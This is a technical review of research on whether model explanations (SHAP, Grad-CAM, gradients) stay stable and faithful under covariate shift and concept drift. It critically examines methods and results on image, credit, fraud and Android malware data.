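Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, explain a prediction by selecting image regions one at a time. They add noise to the model's weights and favour regions where the model's gradients still resemble those on training images. For a bird classifier, the method raised the insertion score from 0.725 to 0.737 on familiar photographs and from 0.523 to 0.556 on a related collection. The gap between the two collections shrank only from 0.20 to 0.18.

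For an object detector, the insertion score improved in every comparison, but the deletion score usually got worse. On familiar images, the deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.073 to 0.126. One of the shifted sets for the bird classifier contained only non-animal objects, such as peppers. The classifier has no correct label for a pepper, so results on that set are weak evidence about covariate shift.

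*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* updates the explainer when the inputs change. The explainer describes a model's internal activity as a weighted sum of directions from a learned set, called a dictionary. If the activity on new inputs lies along a direction 30° away from the one the dictionary covers, the explainer misses a quarter (sin²30°) of the activity's energy. The method finds the directions that carry the most energy on unlabelled new inputs, rotates the dictionary onto them while changing it as little as possible, and refits it by regression. In tests of causal faithfulness on several language models, it matched or beat explainers retrained on the new data.

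The weights in the sum stay the same for any given input, so a ranking of dictionary features by activation size can't change, even though the features now stand for different directions in the model.

### Models trained for consistent explanations

In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found that a model can label an image correctly while its explanation highlights the wrong part. They used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and tested each model on a location absent from its training data. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heat map, sometimes highlighted tree branches even though the model had named the animal correctly.

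The ordinary model's average insertion score fell from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones. The score also fell with two training methods designed to keep predictions accurate in new domains, from 0.742 to 0.597 with GroupDRO and from 0.612 to 0.520 with IRM. Li and colleagues do not report these averages for correct predictions alone, and the ordinary model labelled only 46% of images from new locations correctly. The evidence that correct predictions can have unreliable explanations therefore comes mainly from the example images.

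A heat map that highlights branches may also be an accurate description of a model that uses branches. In that case it is the model that needs to change, and their method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), does change it. DRE takes two images x and x′ with the same label from different domains, blends them, and minimises

prediction loss + λ·D[g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)] + γ(‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁).

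Here g is the explanation, τ is the share of the first image in the blend, and D is a distance. The middle term requires the explanation of the blended image to match the two images' explanations blended in the same proportion. The last term favours explanations that highlight few pixels, because a map that spreads importance evenly would satisfy the middle term trivially.

The middle term does not directly require the two explanations to agree or to focus on the animal. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the term is zero even if the model uses only the background. Any improvement in which features the model uses needs a separate check.

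The next table compares ordinary training with DRE on new domains. VLCS contains about 25,000 images from four photo collections. Inconsistency is the middle term, scaled so that ordinary training averages 1.

| Data | Inconsistency | Insertion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 1.00 → 0.22 | 0.584 → 0.644 | 46.1% → 53.0% |
| VLCS | 1.00 → 0.29 | 0.819 → 0.840 | 77.5% → 79.5% |

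They also predicted how built-up land was, each time testing on one of nine world regions left out of training. The cosine similarity between the model's feature importance and that of expert-verified models rose from −0.113 to 0.471, and the prediction error fell by 18.5%. The relation between land features and building may differ between continents, so this test may include concept drift.

The gains in insertion and accuracy are better evidence than the large fall in inconsistency, because DRE minimises inconsistency directly. On one VLCS collection, a version without the middle term cut inconsistency by 64%, but its insertion score fell from 0.758 to 0.698 and its accuracy from 74.6% to 71.2%. This version only made the explanations sparser. Halving every value in two maps would halve the L1 distance between them without changing the order of the pixels. On Terra Incognita, an earlier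 consistency method, CGC, also had low inconsistency (0.39) but the worst insertion score of the six methods (0.298).

The paper gives two inconsistency values for full DRE on that VLCS collection, 0.229 and 0.773, so we can't tell whether sparsity alone reduced inconsistency more than full DRE did. Sparsity alone did make the explanations less faithful.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Attribution to Action* that methods like DRE can still focus on irrelevant regions. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network to mark the useful part of each image. The classifier should be confident when it is given only that part and unsure when it is given only the rest, and its Grad-CAM map should match the marked part. ALIGN keeps DRE's blending as an extra term.

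ALIGN had better accuracy, sufficiency and comprehensiveness than DRE on Terra Incognita and VLCS. The gains in sufficiency and comprehensiveness are less surprising because ALIGN's training objective rewards nearly the same properties. The second network also learns from the classifier, so it may mark branches if the classifier relies on them. Accuracy in new domains is therefore a more independent check.

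### Retraining with smaller changes in explanations

A lender might tell an applicant that it rejected them mainly because of their low salary, then retrain its model so that credit score matters more. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) use this example to ask which training choices keep explanations stable.

Their theory covers gradient explanations when someone continues training a model on slightly shifted data. Let d be the distance between the two datasets after pairing each old example with a new one as closely as possible. Let L measure how sensitive the original model is to its inputs, and let γ be the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Apart from a small constant, the parameters can change by at most about

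√(L·d/γ).

With L fixed, quadrupling the weight decay halves this limit, and quadrupling the shift doubles it. The average change in the gradients is at most the change in the parameters times a factor K. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, K grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, has lower curvature, which lowers the limit on the change in the gradients.

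The theory assumes the loss is locally quadratic with a single minimum. Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as a guide to which choices help, not as estimates of how far explanations will move. Even a tight bound would guarantee a stable ranking only where the gaps between features' importance scores are large enough.

They tested the theory on three tabular datasets: life expectancy by country, loan applications and personal income. For the first, they compared models trained on data from before 2012 with models trained on all years, so the new dataset contained the old one. For the other two, they added random noise to the training inputs. Because the labels stayed the same, the noise also blurred P(Y|X) slightly, so these two experiments are imperfect tests of covariate shift.

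On the life-expectancy data, raising the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the average change in gradients from 0.122 to 0.010 with continued training, and from 0.150 to 0.003 with retraining from scratch. Replacing ReLU with a smooth softplus roughly halved the change after retraining. Stronger weight decay can make every gradient smaller, so a smaller change does not by itself mean a more stable feature ranking. The overlap of the top five features is better evidence of stable rankings, and it also improved with more weight decay and smoother activations.

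The next table compares explanation methods after retraining from scratch with the same starting weights. The first number in each cell is the average share of the top three features that stayed in the top three with the same sign. The second is the share of inputs for which all three did.

| Method | Life expectancy | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.63, 0.18 | 0.51, 0.07 | 0.87, 0.62 |
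| SmoothGrad | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.63, 0.18 | 0.95, 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.58, 0.13 | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.88, 0.65 |

On the loan data, the gradient method kept about half of its top three features on average but kept all three for only 7% of applicants. Neither number measures whether the top feature stayed first. The income data have six features, which makes overlap more likely. The results also lack a comparison with models retrained on fresh samples of the original data, so they don't separate the effect of the shift from ordinary variation.

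SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an input, so the effects of small changes in the model tend to cancel out. In a ReLU network, enough noise would make the average nearly the same for every input. High stability may therefore come partly from smoothing away real differences between applicants.

Another approach is to retrain many times and rank features by how reliably they matter. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refit a model on repeated resamples and score each feature by

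(1 − P₀)·m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which its total SHAP score is zero, m is the median of its nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation of its totals. In a simulation with ten real signals among 1,000 features, eight signals ranked in the top 12, even with only ten refits. A single SHAP run gave the strongest signal a score of zero.

This score can rank a steady feature above a more important one. With no zeros, a feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20, while one with a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36. Every refit uses a resample of the same data, so the method measures sampling and training noise but does not test covariate shift.

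### When an explanation should change

A faithful explanation has to change if the model uses different features on the new inputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability score that penalises even these correct changes. For covariate shift, the score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the distance between the average explanations on the old and new inputs. In the earlier model x₁² + 3x₂, shifting the range of x₁ from 0–1 to 2–3 changes the average slopes from (1, 3) to (5, 3). Δ is then 4 and the score is 0.2, although both explanations are correct. An explainer that always returned (1, 3) would get the maximum score of 1, despite being wrong on the new inputs.

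Sengupta and colleagues' formal requirement is more reasonable than the score, because it allows explanations to change in proportion to the shift, and the correct slopes satisfy it. In one test, a constant explainer was perfectly stable over time but useless for selecting predictive features, while gradient times input was unstable but selected them well. They conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient. The toy model shows that a high stability score is not necessary either. Repeatability can still be useful for choosing between noisy rankings, as it was in GPrune-LLM.

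Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that existing robustness metrics count changes in the network's behaviour as faults in the attribution method. The metrics compare explanations for two inputs that look alike and count a large difference against the method, even though the network may respond to the two inputs differently. In one example, adding noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the copies of an image. Explanations that changed along with those predictions might have been correct.

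Their alternative compares explanations only for inputs that are close together and get similar raw scores for the predicted class. They train an image generator to produce such inputs, then measure the average distance between the explanations. They tested it on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each with one well-trained and one badly trained network. Their metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older metric ranked them differently.

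Similar outputs do not guarantee that the network used the same features. The function max(x₁, x₂) gives 1 for both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its output depends on x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second. A faithful gradient explanation has to switch from x₁ to x₂, and the new metric would penalise it. The metric also allows large differences in output. In the paper's examples, the raw score could change by 5, enough to lower a two-class probability from 99.8% to 73% if the other class's score stayed the same. The argument against the older metrics is sound, but the new metric only partly solves the problem.

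Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad, the most stable method in the retraining tests, was the second most robust and the least faithful. Its low faithfulness score may come from the test rather than from a real trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. The test replaces pixels with a baseline value. Picard and colleagues found that replacing features with zero favours gradient times input over plain gradients, and SmoothGrad averages plain gradients.

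A feature inside a language model can also keep detecting the same thing while its effect on the output changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a feature that detects whether a name plays a certain role in a sentence. After the prompts were reworded, the feature still detected the role perfectly, but removing it changed the output less. The feature would work as a monitor on the new prompts, but its old importance score would be too high.

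The objection applies to the methods in this section to different degrees. PRoFILE recomputes its scores for each new input, so its ranking can change when the model uses different features, provided the loss estimates remain accurate. The adaptive dictionary also follows the model's activity on new inputs, though its fixed activations could hide a change in importance like the one in the language-model feature. The region-selection method recomputes its explanations too, but its preference for familiar gradients could hide a region that the model uses.

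ROPE rightly aims for agreement with the model, but a single simple explanation may have to compromise. For x₁² + 3x₂ with x₁ spread evenly over 0–3, the best linear explanation gives both features a slope of 3, whether we minimise the average squared error or the largest error. The features therefore tie, although x₂ matters more when x₁ is below 1 and x₁ matters more when it is above 2. Using several local explanations, as the better version of ROPE does, reduces this problem.

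DRE and ALIGN answer the objection only if training has made the model use the same features across domains. Matching heat maps do not prove this, so the removal tests matter more than the consistency score. Meyer and colleagues' training choices also stabilise the model itself, which is reasonable under covariate shift if the old model fits the new inputs well. After concept drift, the model and its explanations may both need to change. If the lender stabilised only the explanation, it would keep telling applicants to raise their salaries after the model had started giving more weight to credit scores.

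## Feature rankings followed over time in fraud, credit and malware data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers designed the shift, for instance by halving an input range or replacing one text with another. Data ordered by time contain the shifts that occur in deployment, where many features change slightly at once. These data rarely isolate covariate shift, because over the same months fraudsters may change their methods, the share of fraud may rise or fall, and the company may retrain its model.

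The possible causes of a changed ranking depend on whether the model was retrained. Gradient and SHAP scores use no labels, so a fixed model's ranking can change only because of the inputs, the background data or sampling noise, even if P(Y|X) also changed (concept drift). A retrained model's ranking can also change because of concept drift, the amount of training data or the random seed. Concept drift can still affect a fixed model's ranking if the analyst selects cases by their labels, because it changes which inputs are selected. For example, when fraudsters change their methods, the confirmed frauds have different inputs, so the ranking for that group can change.

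### A fixed fraud detector in four later windows

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Samuel Ozechi tracked a fraud detector over time on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of 590,540 real online card payments. The detector is an isolation forest, which uses no fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a payment as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of payments and applied it unchanged to the other 40%, divided into four equal windows. The dataset spans about six months, so each window covers roughly two to three weeks.

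The importance scores come from ExIFFI, which follows a payment through each tree. At every split, it divides the number of training payments in the group before the split by the number in the payment's group afterwards, and adds the result to the score of the feature used there. A split that moves a payment from a group of 100 into a group of 2 adds 50 to the feature's score, while one that moves it into a group of 98 adds about 1. Because the forest is fixed and the counts come from the training data, a given payment always gets the same scores, and the average ranking can change only if the mix of payments changes.

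In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution than in training, according to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But the samples were so large that a gap of about 0.6 percentage points was enough for significance at the 5% level. The largest gap for any feature was 22.5 points, but the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, stayed below 0.002, so the covariate shift was small for most features.

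Ozechi also ran two tests for concept drift. In the first, a random forest trained with fraud labels did not do significantly worse in any later window than in the training period. In the second, Ozechi trained another classifier to tell new payments from old ones, with and without the fraud label as an extra input. If P(Y|X) had changed, the label should have helped, but accuracy was 68% to 70% either way. This test could easily miss a change, because only about 4% of the payments were fraudulent. Even if the label had let the classifier classify all of them correctly, accuracy would have risen by only about one point.

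The rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows are lower than one might expect for such a small shift, probably because importance was spread across many features. The top five held only 17% to 18% of the total, so many features had nearly equal scores and a small change could reorder them. Ozechi does not report the correlation between two samples from the same window, which would show how much of the reordering is noise. Comparing only neighbouring windows can also hide a slow drift. If each step reshuffled the order independently, the first and last windows would correlate at about 0.55, but if the reordering is mostly noise, the correlation would still be about 0.82.

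### Do the top features still matter?

Ozechi tested faithfulness by replacing each payment's five top-ranked features with their training-period medians and measuring how much the anomaly score changed. Replacing only the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. The ratio fell to 12.2 with twenty features, since a larger random set is more likely to include some that affect the score.

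For the fixed forest, replacing the top five features changed the score by 3.49% on average in the first window and 3.17% in the last. Ozechi interprets this as a loss of fidelity caused by drift, but a forest trained on the last window showed a similar fall, from 3.06% to 2.89%. Importance had also spread over slightly more features. If the top five matter a little less, replacing them will have a smaller effect even when the ranking is perfectly faithful. To show that the ranking had become less faithful, we would need to find five other features whose replacement had a larger effect.

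Ozechi then retrained the forest on all payments up to the end of each window and tested whether the old forest's explanations still applied. The table shows the average change in the new forest's score when Ozechi replaced five features chosen in one of three ways.

| Window | Chosen by the new forest's explanation | Chosen by the old forest's explanation | Chosen at random | Old as a share of new |
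|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 0.72 |

The old explanations were far better than random choice, but they missed about a quarter of the effect. Subtracting the random baseline hardly changes this result, as the old explanations still had 70% to 77% of the new ones' advantage over random choice.

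The gap was present in the first window and did not grow, so it may come mostly from switching forests. Two forests trained on the same payments with different random splits would also differ, and comparing such a pair would show how much of the missing quarter is unrelated to drift. The old forest's explanations also appear to have been computed on the new payments. In that case, the experiment measures how well explanations transfer between models, not whether a ranking computed on old payments still fits new ones.

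### Why detection still worsened

The fixed forest became worse at finding fraud. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, and the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) fell by 46%. Ozechi attributes the decline to the shifted inputs, since the tests found no concept drift.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the random forest kept its performance on the same windows, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise fraud. The isolation forest never learned to use that information. It flags unusual payments, so it detects fraud only to the extent that fraudulent payments look unusual.

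Newer forests declined as well. The one trained on the third window did best on the first window, with an F1 score of 0.30, and scored 0.22 on the last. A weakening link between unusual payments and fraud explains this better than an outdated forest does, because the first window's payments were older than the forest's training data.

This can happen while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose half of all payments from a new device to a foreign shop are fraudulent, compared with 1% of very large hotel bookings, and the forest flags both as unusual. If the holidays bring more of these bookings, a smaller share of the flagged payments will be fraudulent, even though the risk of each kind of payment has not changed.

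The overall fraud rate fell by 13%, from 4.32% in the first window to 3.75% in the last, which accounts for only part of the decline in the forest's precision. If the forest had caught the same share of frauds and raised false alarms on the same share of legitimate payments, its precision would have fallen by at most 13%.

### Fraud cases hidden in the average

A ranking averaged over all payments barely reflects frauds, because they are so rare. Suppose that 0.5% of payments are fraudulent and two features have the following made-up importance scores.

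| Feature | Ordinary payments, both months | Frauds, month 1 | Frauds, month 2 | All payments, month 1 | All payments, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 4 | 3 | 1.015 | 1.010 |
| B | 0.80 | 3 | 5 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

The ranking reverses among the frauds, but the overall scores barely change. The overall ranking would also reverse in the second month only if frauds made up more than 9% of all payments.

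*Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) measured this effect on Sparkov, a synthetic set of card payments covering 2019 and 2020. Wu used gradient-boosted trees trained to give more weight to larger frauds. One version was trained on the first three months and kept fixed for the other 21, while the other was retrained every month on all the data so far. The SHAP method takes its reference values from the trees, so changing background data cannot affect the fixed model's ranking.

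The table gives the lowest Kendall's tau between the first audited month's ranking and any later month's, followed by the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the importance scores of consecutive months. The top 1% are the payments that the model scores as most suspicious.

| Payments explained | Fixed model | Retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97, 0.012 | 0.71, 0.037 |
| Top 1% | 0.89, 0.043 | 0.72, 0.061 |
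| Confirmed frauds | 0.82, 0.057 | 0.68, 0.074 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.97 means that 1.5% of feature pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.82 means that 9% did. Checking only the fixed model's overall ranking would have shown almost no change, even though the ranking for frauds changed much more.

Some of the difference between the groups is noise. The overall figures use 2,000 payments a month, but the months contain only 258 to 592 frauds. Wu recalculated the overall distance with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 payments and got 0.017, 0.012 and 0.009. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and these figures shrink almost that fast, so much of the overall distance must be noise. With only 400 payments, about the average number of frauds in a month, the overall distance would be roughly 0.027, nearly half of the 0.057 for frauds. Taking the lowest of many monthly taus also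 exaggerates the noise in a small group. The ranking for frauds probably did change more than the overall ranking, but by less than the table suggests. Comparing random halves of each month's frauds would give a better estimate of the noise.

Retraining changed the ranking more than the new payments did. In the worst month, 14.5% of feature pairs in the retrained model's overall ranking were in a different order, nearly ten times the share in the fixed model's. Part of this may come from the growing training set, since the later models were trained on many more months than the first. Wu does not compare models trained on the same months with different seeds, so the share due to chance is unknown.

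Monitoring frauds separately requires confirmed labels, which arrive late. The top 1% of alerts are available immediately and are the cases that analysts review. However, a retrained model selects different alerts, so a change in the feature ranking for these alerts reflects changes in both the explanations and the cases being explained.

### Credit models from year to year

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained gradient-boosted trees on 1.1 million loans that Lending Club, an American lender, issued between 2007 and 2016. The model then stayed fixed, and its SHAP rankings of 18 features for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.9959. With 18 features, this correlation means the squared rank differences add up to 4, so exactly two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. The top five were the same in both years, and the top ten had nine features in common, so one of the swaps was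 between tenth and eleventh place.

The inputs changed more than the ranking did. Tiwari measured how far they had drifted from the training years with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each range of a feature. The index for the proportion of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, above the 0.25 that analysts often treat as substantial drift. The index for the interest rate, the most important feature, rose from 0.07 to 0.15.

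The result covers only the change from 2017 to 2018. Tiwari gives no correlation with the ranking for 2007–2016, so the order may have changed more between the training years and 2017. The 2018 data are also an unusual sample. They include only the 56,311 loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off, compared with 169,300 loans for 2017. Many other 2018 loans were probably still being repaid. Excluding them can change both P(X) and P(Y|X), but not the fixed model's SHAP values for a given loan.

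In the Lending Club data, the default rate fell by 32% between 2017 and 2018 and PR-AUC fell by 27%, but the model ranked borrowers by risk equally well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 in both years. PR-AUC can fall a long way just because the outcome becomes rarer. In the fraud data, the isolation forest's PR-AUC fell much further after a much smaller drop in the fraud rate, so the forest probably did become worse at separating frauds from other payments.

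*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) used loan data from 2015 to 2024 that appear to be at least partly simulated. Each year, John retrained gradient-boosted trees on all the earlier years. Kendall's tau between the SHAP rankings of consecutive years ranged from 0.758 to 0.912, so 4% to 12% of feature pairs changed order. The cosine similarity of the SHAP scores never fell below 0.991, so a bank that monitored only that measure would have missed the reordering.

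During the simulated recession of 2020 and 2021, income and employment status became more important and credit score became less important. John calls this concept drift in the model's reasoning, but covariate shift could produce some of it. Unemployment in the data rose from about 5% to more than 15%. In a linear model with a fixed effect of employment, that rise would about double the average absolute SHAP value of employment status if the background data came from before the recession, and multiply it by 2.7 if the background data came from the recession. Employment status would move up the ranking even if unemployed borrowers were no more likely to default than before.

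John also tested ways to make the explanations more stable. Drawing the background data from a sliding window of recent applicants gave the most consistent results. Training a simple regression to approximate the SHAP values and smooth out sharp changes was about as stable. Greater stability is a weak argument for either method, because the models differed from year to year and a faithful ranking should sometimes have changed.

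### Android malware over twelve years

The largest changes in ranking appear in the malware data. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They described each app with 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages. For each month, they computed SHAP values for a neural network's predictions on 100 apps, using 100 other apps as background data.

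The top 100 features of consecutive months had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.1, or about 18 shared features, compared with about two for random lists. When describing this test, Haque and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the detector or kept it fixed, so the low overlap cannot be attributed to changes in the inputs alone.

Much of the instability could also come from the explainer. One hundred apps are a small sample for ranking thousands of features, and two runs of SHAP on the same app can give different results, as happened with the loan applicant in the opening section. Haque and colleagues repeated each monthly run five times for their longer lists of 1,000 features. They report only the differences between months, though the overlap between repeats from the same month would show how much of the change is noise.

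The same method produced much more stable rankings on API Graph, an older collection of Android apps. The top 1,000 features of consecutive months usually had an overlap above 0.7. This suggests that the explainer does not always produce such unstable lists. But the comparison depends on the number of features in each collection. If API Graph had only slightly more than 1,000, its top 1,000 lists would overlap heavily under any ranking.

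The apps themselves changed. A detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an F1 score of 97.5% on other apps from those years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on later ones. Covariate shift is unlikely to be the only cause, because malware authors imitate harmless apps, which changes P(Y|X). The labels also changed over time. Antivirus programs no longer flag 5% of the apps from 2017 that the dataset labels as malware.

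### Comparing the results

| Data | Model | Shift | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS card payments | Isolation forest, fixed | Between neighbouring windows | Rank correlation | 0.81–0.83 |
| Sparkov card payments, all | Boosted trees, fixed | Over 21 months | Lowest Kendall's tau | 0.97 |
| Sparkov card payments, frauds | Boosted trees, fixed | Over 21 months | Lowest Kendall's tau | 0.82 |
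| Sparkov card payments, all | Boosted trees, retrained monthly | Over 21 months | Lowest Kendall's tau | 0.71 |
| Sparkov card payments, frauds | Boosted trees, retrained monthly | Over 21 months | Lowest Kendall's tau | 0.68 |
| Lending Club loans | Boosted trees, fixed | 2017 to 2018 | Spearman's rho | 0.996 |
| Loan data, 2015–2024 | Boosted trees, retrained yearly | Between consecutive years | Kendall's tau | 0.758–0.912 |
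| Android apps | Neural network, fixed or retrained not specified | Between consecutive months | Top-100 overlap | About 0.1 |

The measures differ, but the Lending Club result can be converted to Kendall's tau. The two swaps in its ranking reversed 2 of 153 feature pairs, giving a tau of 0.974, close to the 0.97 for all Sparkov payments. The overall feature order hardly changed for these two fixed models. The rankings from the two retrained credit and fraud models changed more, but only Wu compared a fixed and a retrained model on the same data, and those data are synthetic.

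Keeping the model fixed does not guarantee a stable ranking, however, as the isolation forest demonstrates with its 376 closely scored features.

### Monitoring explanations instead of inputs

Monitoring input data for shifts can flag many that do not affect the model, and checking one feature at a time misses changes in how features correlate. The explanation-shift detector of Mougan and colleagues, described in the opening section, instead monitors a fixed model's SHAP values. It uses a classifier to distinguish new SHAP values from old ones. The classifier's AUC is near 0.5 when it cannot tell them apart and near 1 when it almost always can. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients also indicate which features' explanations changed.

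In one test, two features, x₁ and x₂, each kept a standard normal distribution, but the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. The model had learned to predict their product, x₁x₂. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, standard tests on each feature detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

With independent, zero-mean background data, the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ in a product are both x₁x₂/2. Their average is half the correlation, so it rises from 0 to 0.1. The detector correctly reports this change in the explanations, but the ranking stays the same because the two features always receive equal values.

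This also affects a comparison in which the ranking-based measure used by AWS's monitoring service seems to do badly. Mougan and colleagues used the target x₁x₂ + x₃ and gradually increased the correlation between x₁ and x₂. Their detector's output correlated 0.99 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.52 for the ranking-based measure. However, the true ranking never changes in this test, so a measure of changes in order should stay flat. As the correlation between x₁ and x₂ goes from 0 to 1, their average absolute Shapley values rise together from 0.32 to 0.50, while that of x₃ stays at 0.80. The test shows that the detector is more sensitive to changes in explanations, but it doesn't show that the detector is better at finding changes in rank.

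Another of their experiments separates the effects of time and place. They trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The model's explanations for California in 2018 were the closest to those from 2014, so four years made less difference than moving to another state. The explanations for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the place-of-birth feature.

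The detector ignores shifts in features that the model does not use, which avoids many false alarms. It also misses concept drift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, which only labelled data can reveal. In that case a fixed model gives the same predictions and SHAP values as before, even if the predictions are now wrong.

### Does a stable ranking limit the loss of accuracy?

In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) train a model in each of two settings and compare the importance rankings. Their theorem states that if the rank correlation ρ is positive, predictive performance falls from one setting to the other by at most some decreasing function of ρ. If this were true, a company could use the similarity of two rankings to guarantee a level of performance.

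The proof assumes that some set of features has the same relation to the true outcome in every setting, which excludes concept drift for those features. It then defines an effective divergence,

D_eff = Σⱼ φⱼDⱼ,

where φⱼ is the importance of feature j in the original setting and Dⱼ measures how far that feature's distribution has moved. The performance loss is at most a constant times D_eff. This part makes sense, because a shift in a feature that the model ignores should do little harm, although a sum over single features cannot register a change in their correlations.

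The problem is the final step, that D_eff falls as ρ rises. The only importance scores in D_eff are those from the original setting, so the ranking in the new setting cannot affect it. If the most important feature shifts a lot, D_eff is large even when the two rankings are identical.

An earlier example shows how badly the claim can fail. The true relation is Y = 3x₁ − 2x₁² + 2x₂, and the best linear model on inputs between −1 and 1 has slopes of 3 and 2. If x₁ shifts to between 2 and 3, P(Y|X) is unchanged, but a linear model retrained on the new inputs has slopes of −7 and 2. Both models rank x₁ first by the size of its slope, so ρ is 1. But the original model predicts that Y rises with x₁ when it now falls, and the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes drops from 0.96 to −0.12.

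Shoeibi and colleagues present the theorem as intuition rather than a tight guarantee, and their experiment cannot test it properly. They predicted how the activity of about 250,000 RNA transcripts would change in human cells, using measurements from two cell lines and two days. A linear model's rank correlation with the target was 0.44 within one setting, 0.40 across cell lines and 0.01 across days. They attribute the failure across days to a change in the relation between the inputs and the labels. This is concept drift in the training labels, so the failure may fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

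The models also had at most two features, a transcript's abundance and its rank by abundance, which carry nearly the same information. With two features, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, yet the paper describes the correlation between SHAP rankings as "high" across cell lines and "moderate" across days. In a related test, larger shifts in the association between features and labels went with worse predictive performance, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.48 for two kinds of model. But each correlation comes from only six pairs of settings, and with so few pairs, correlations of that size often arise by chance.
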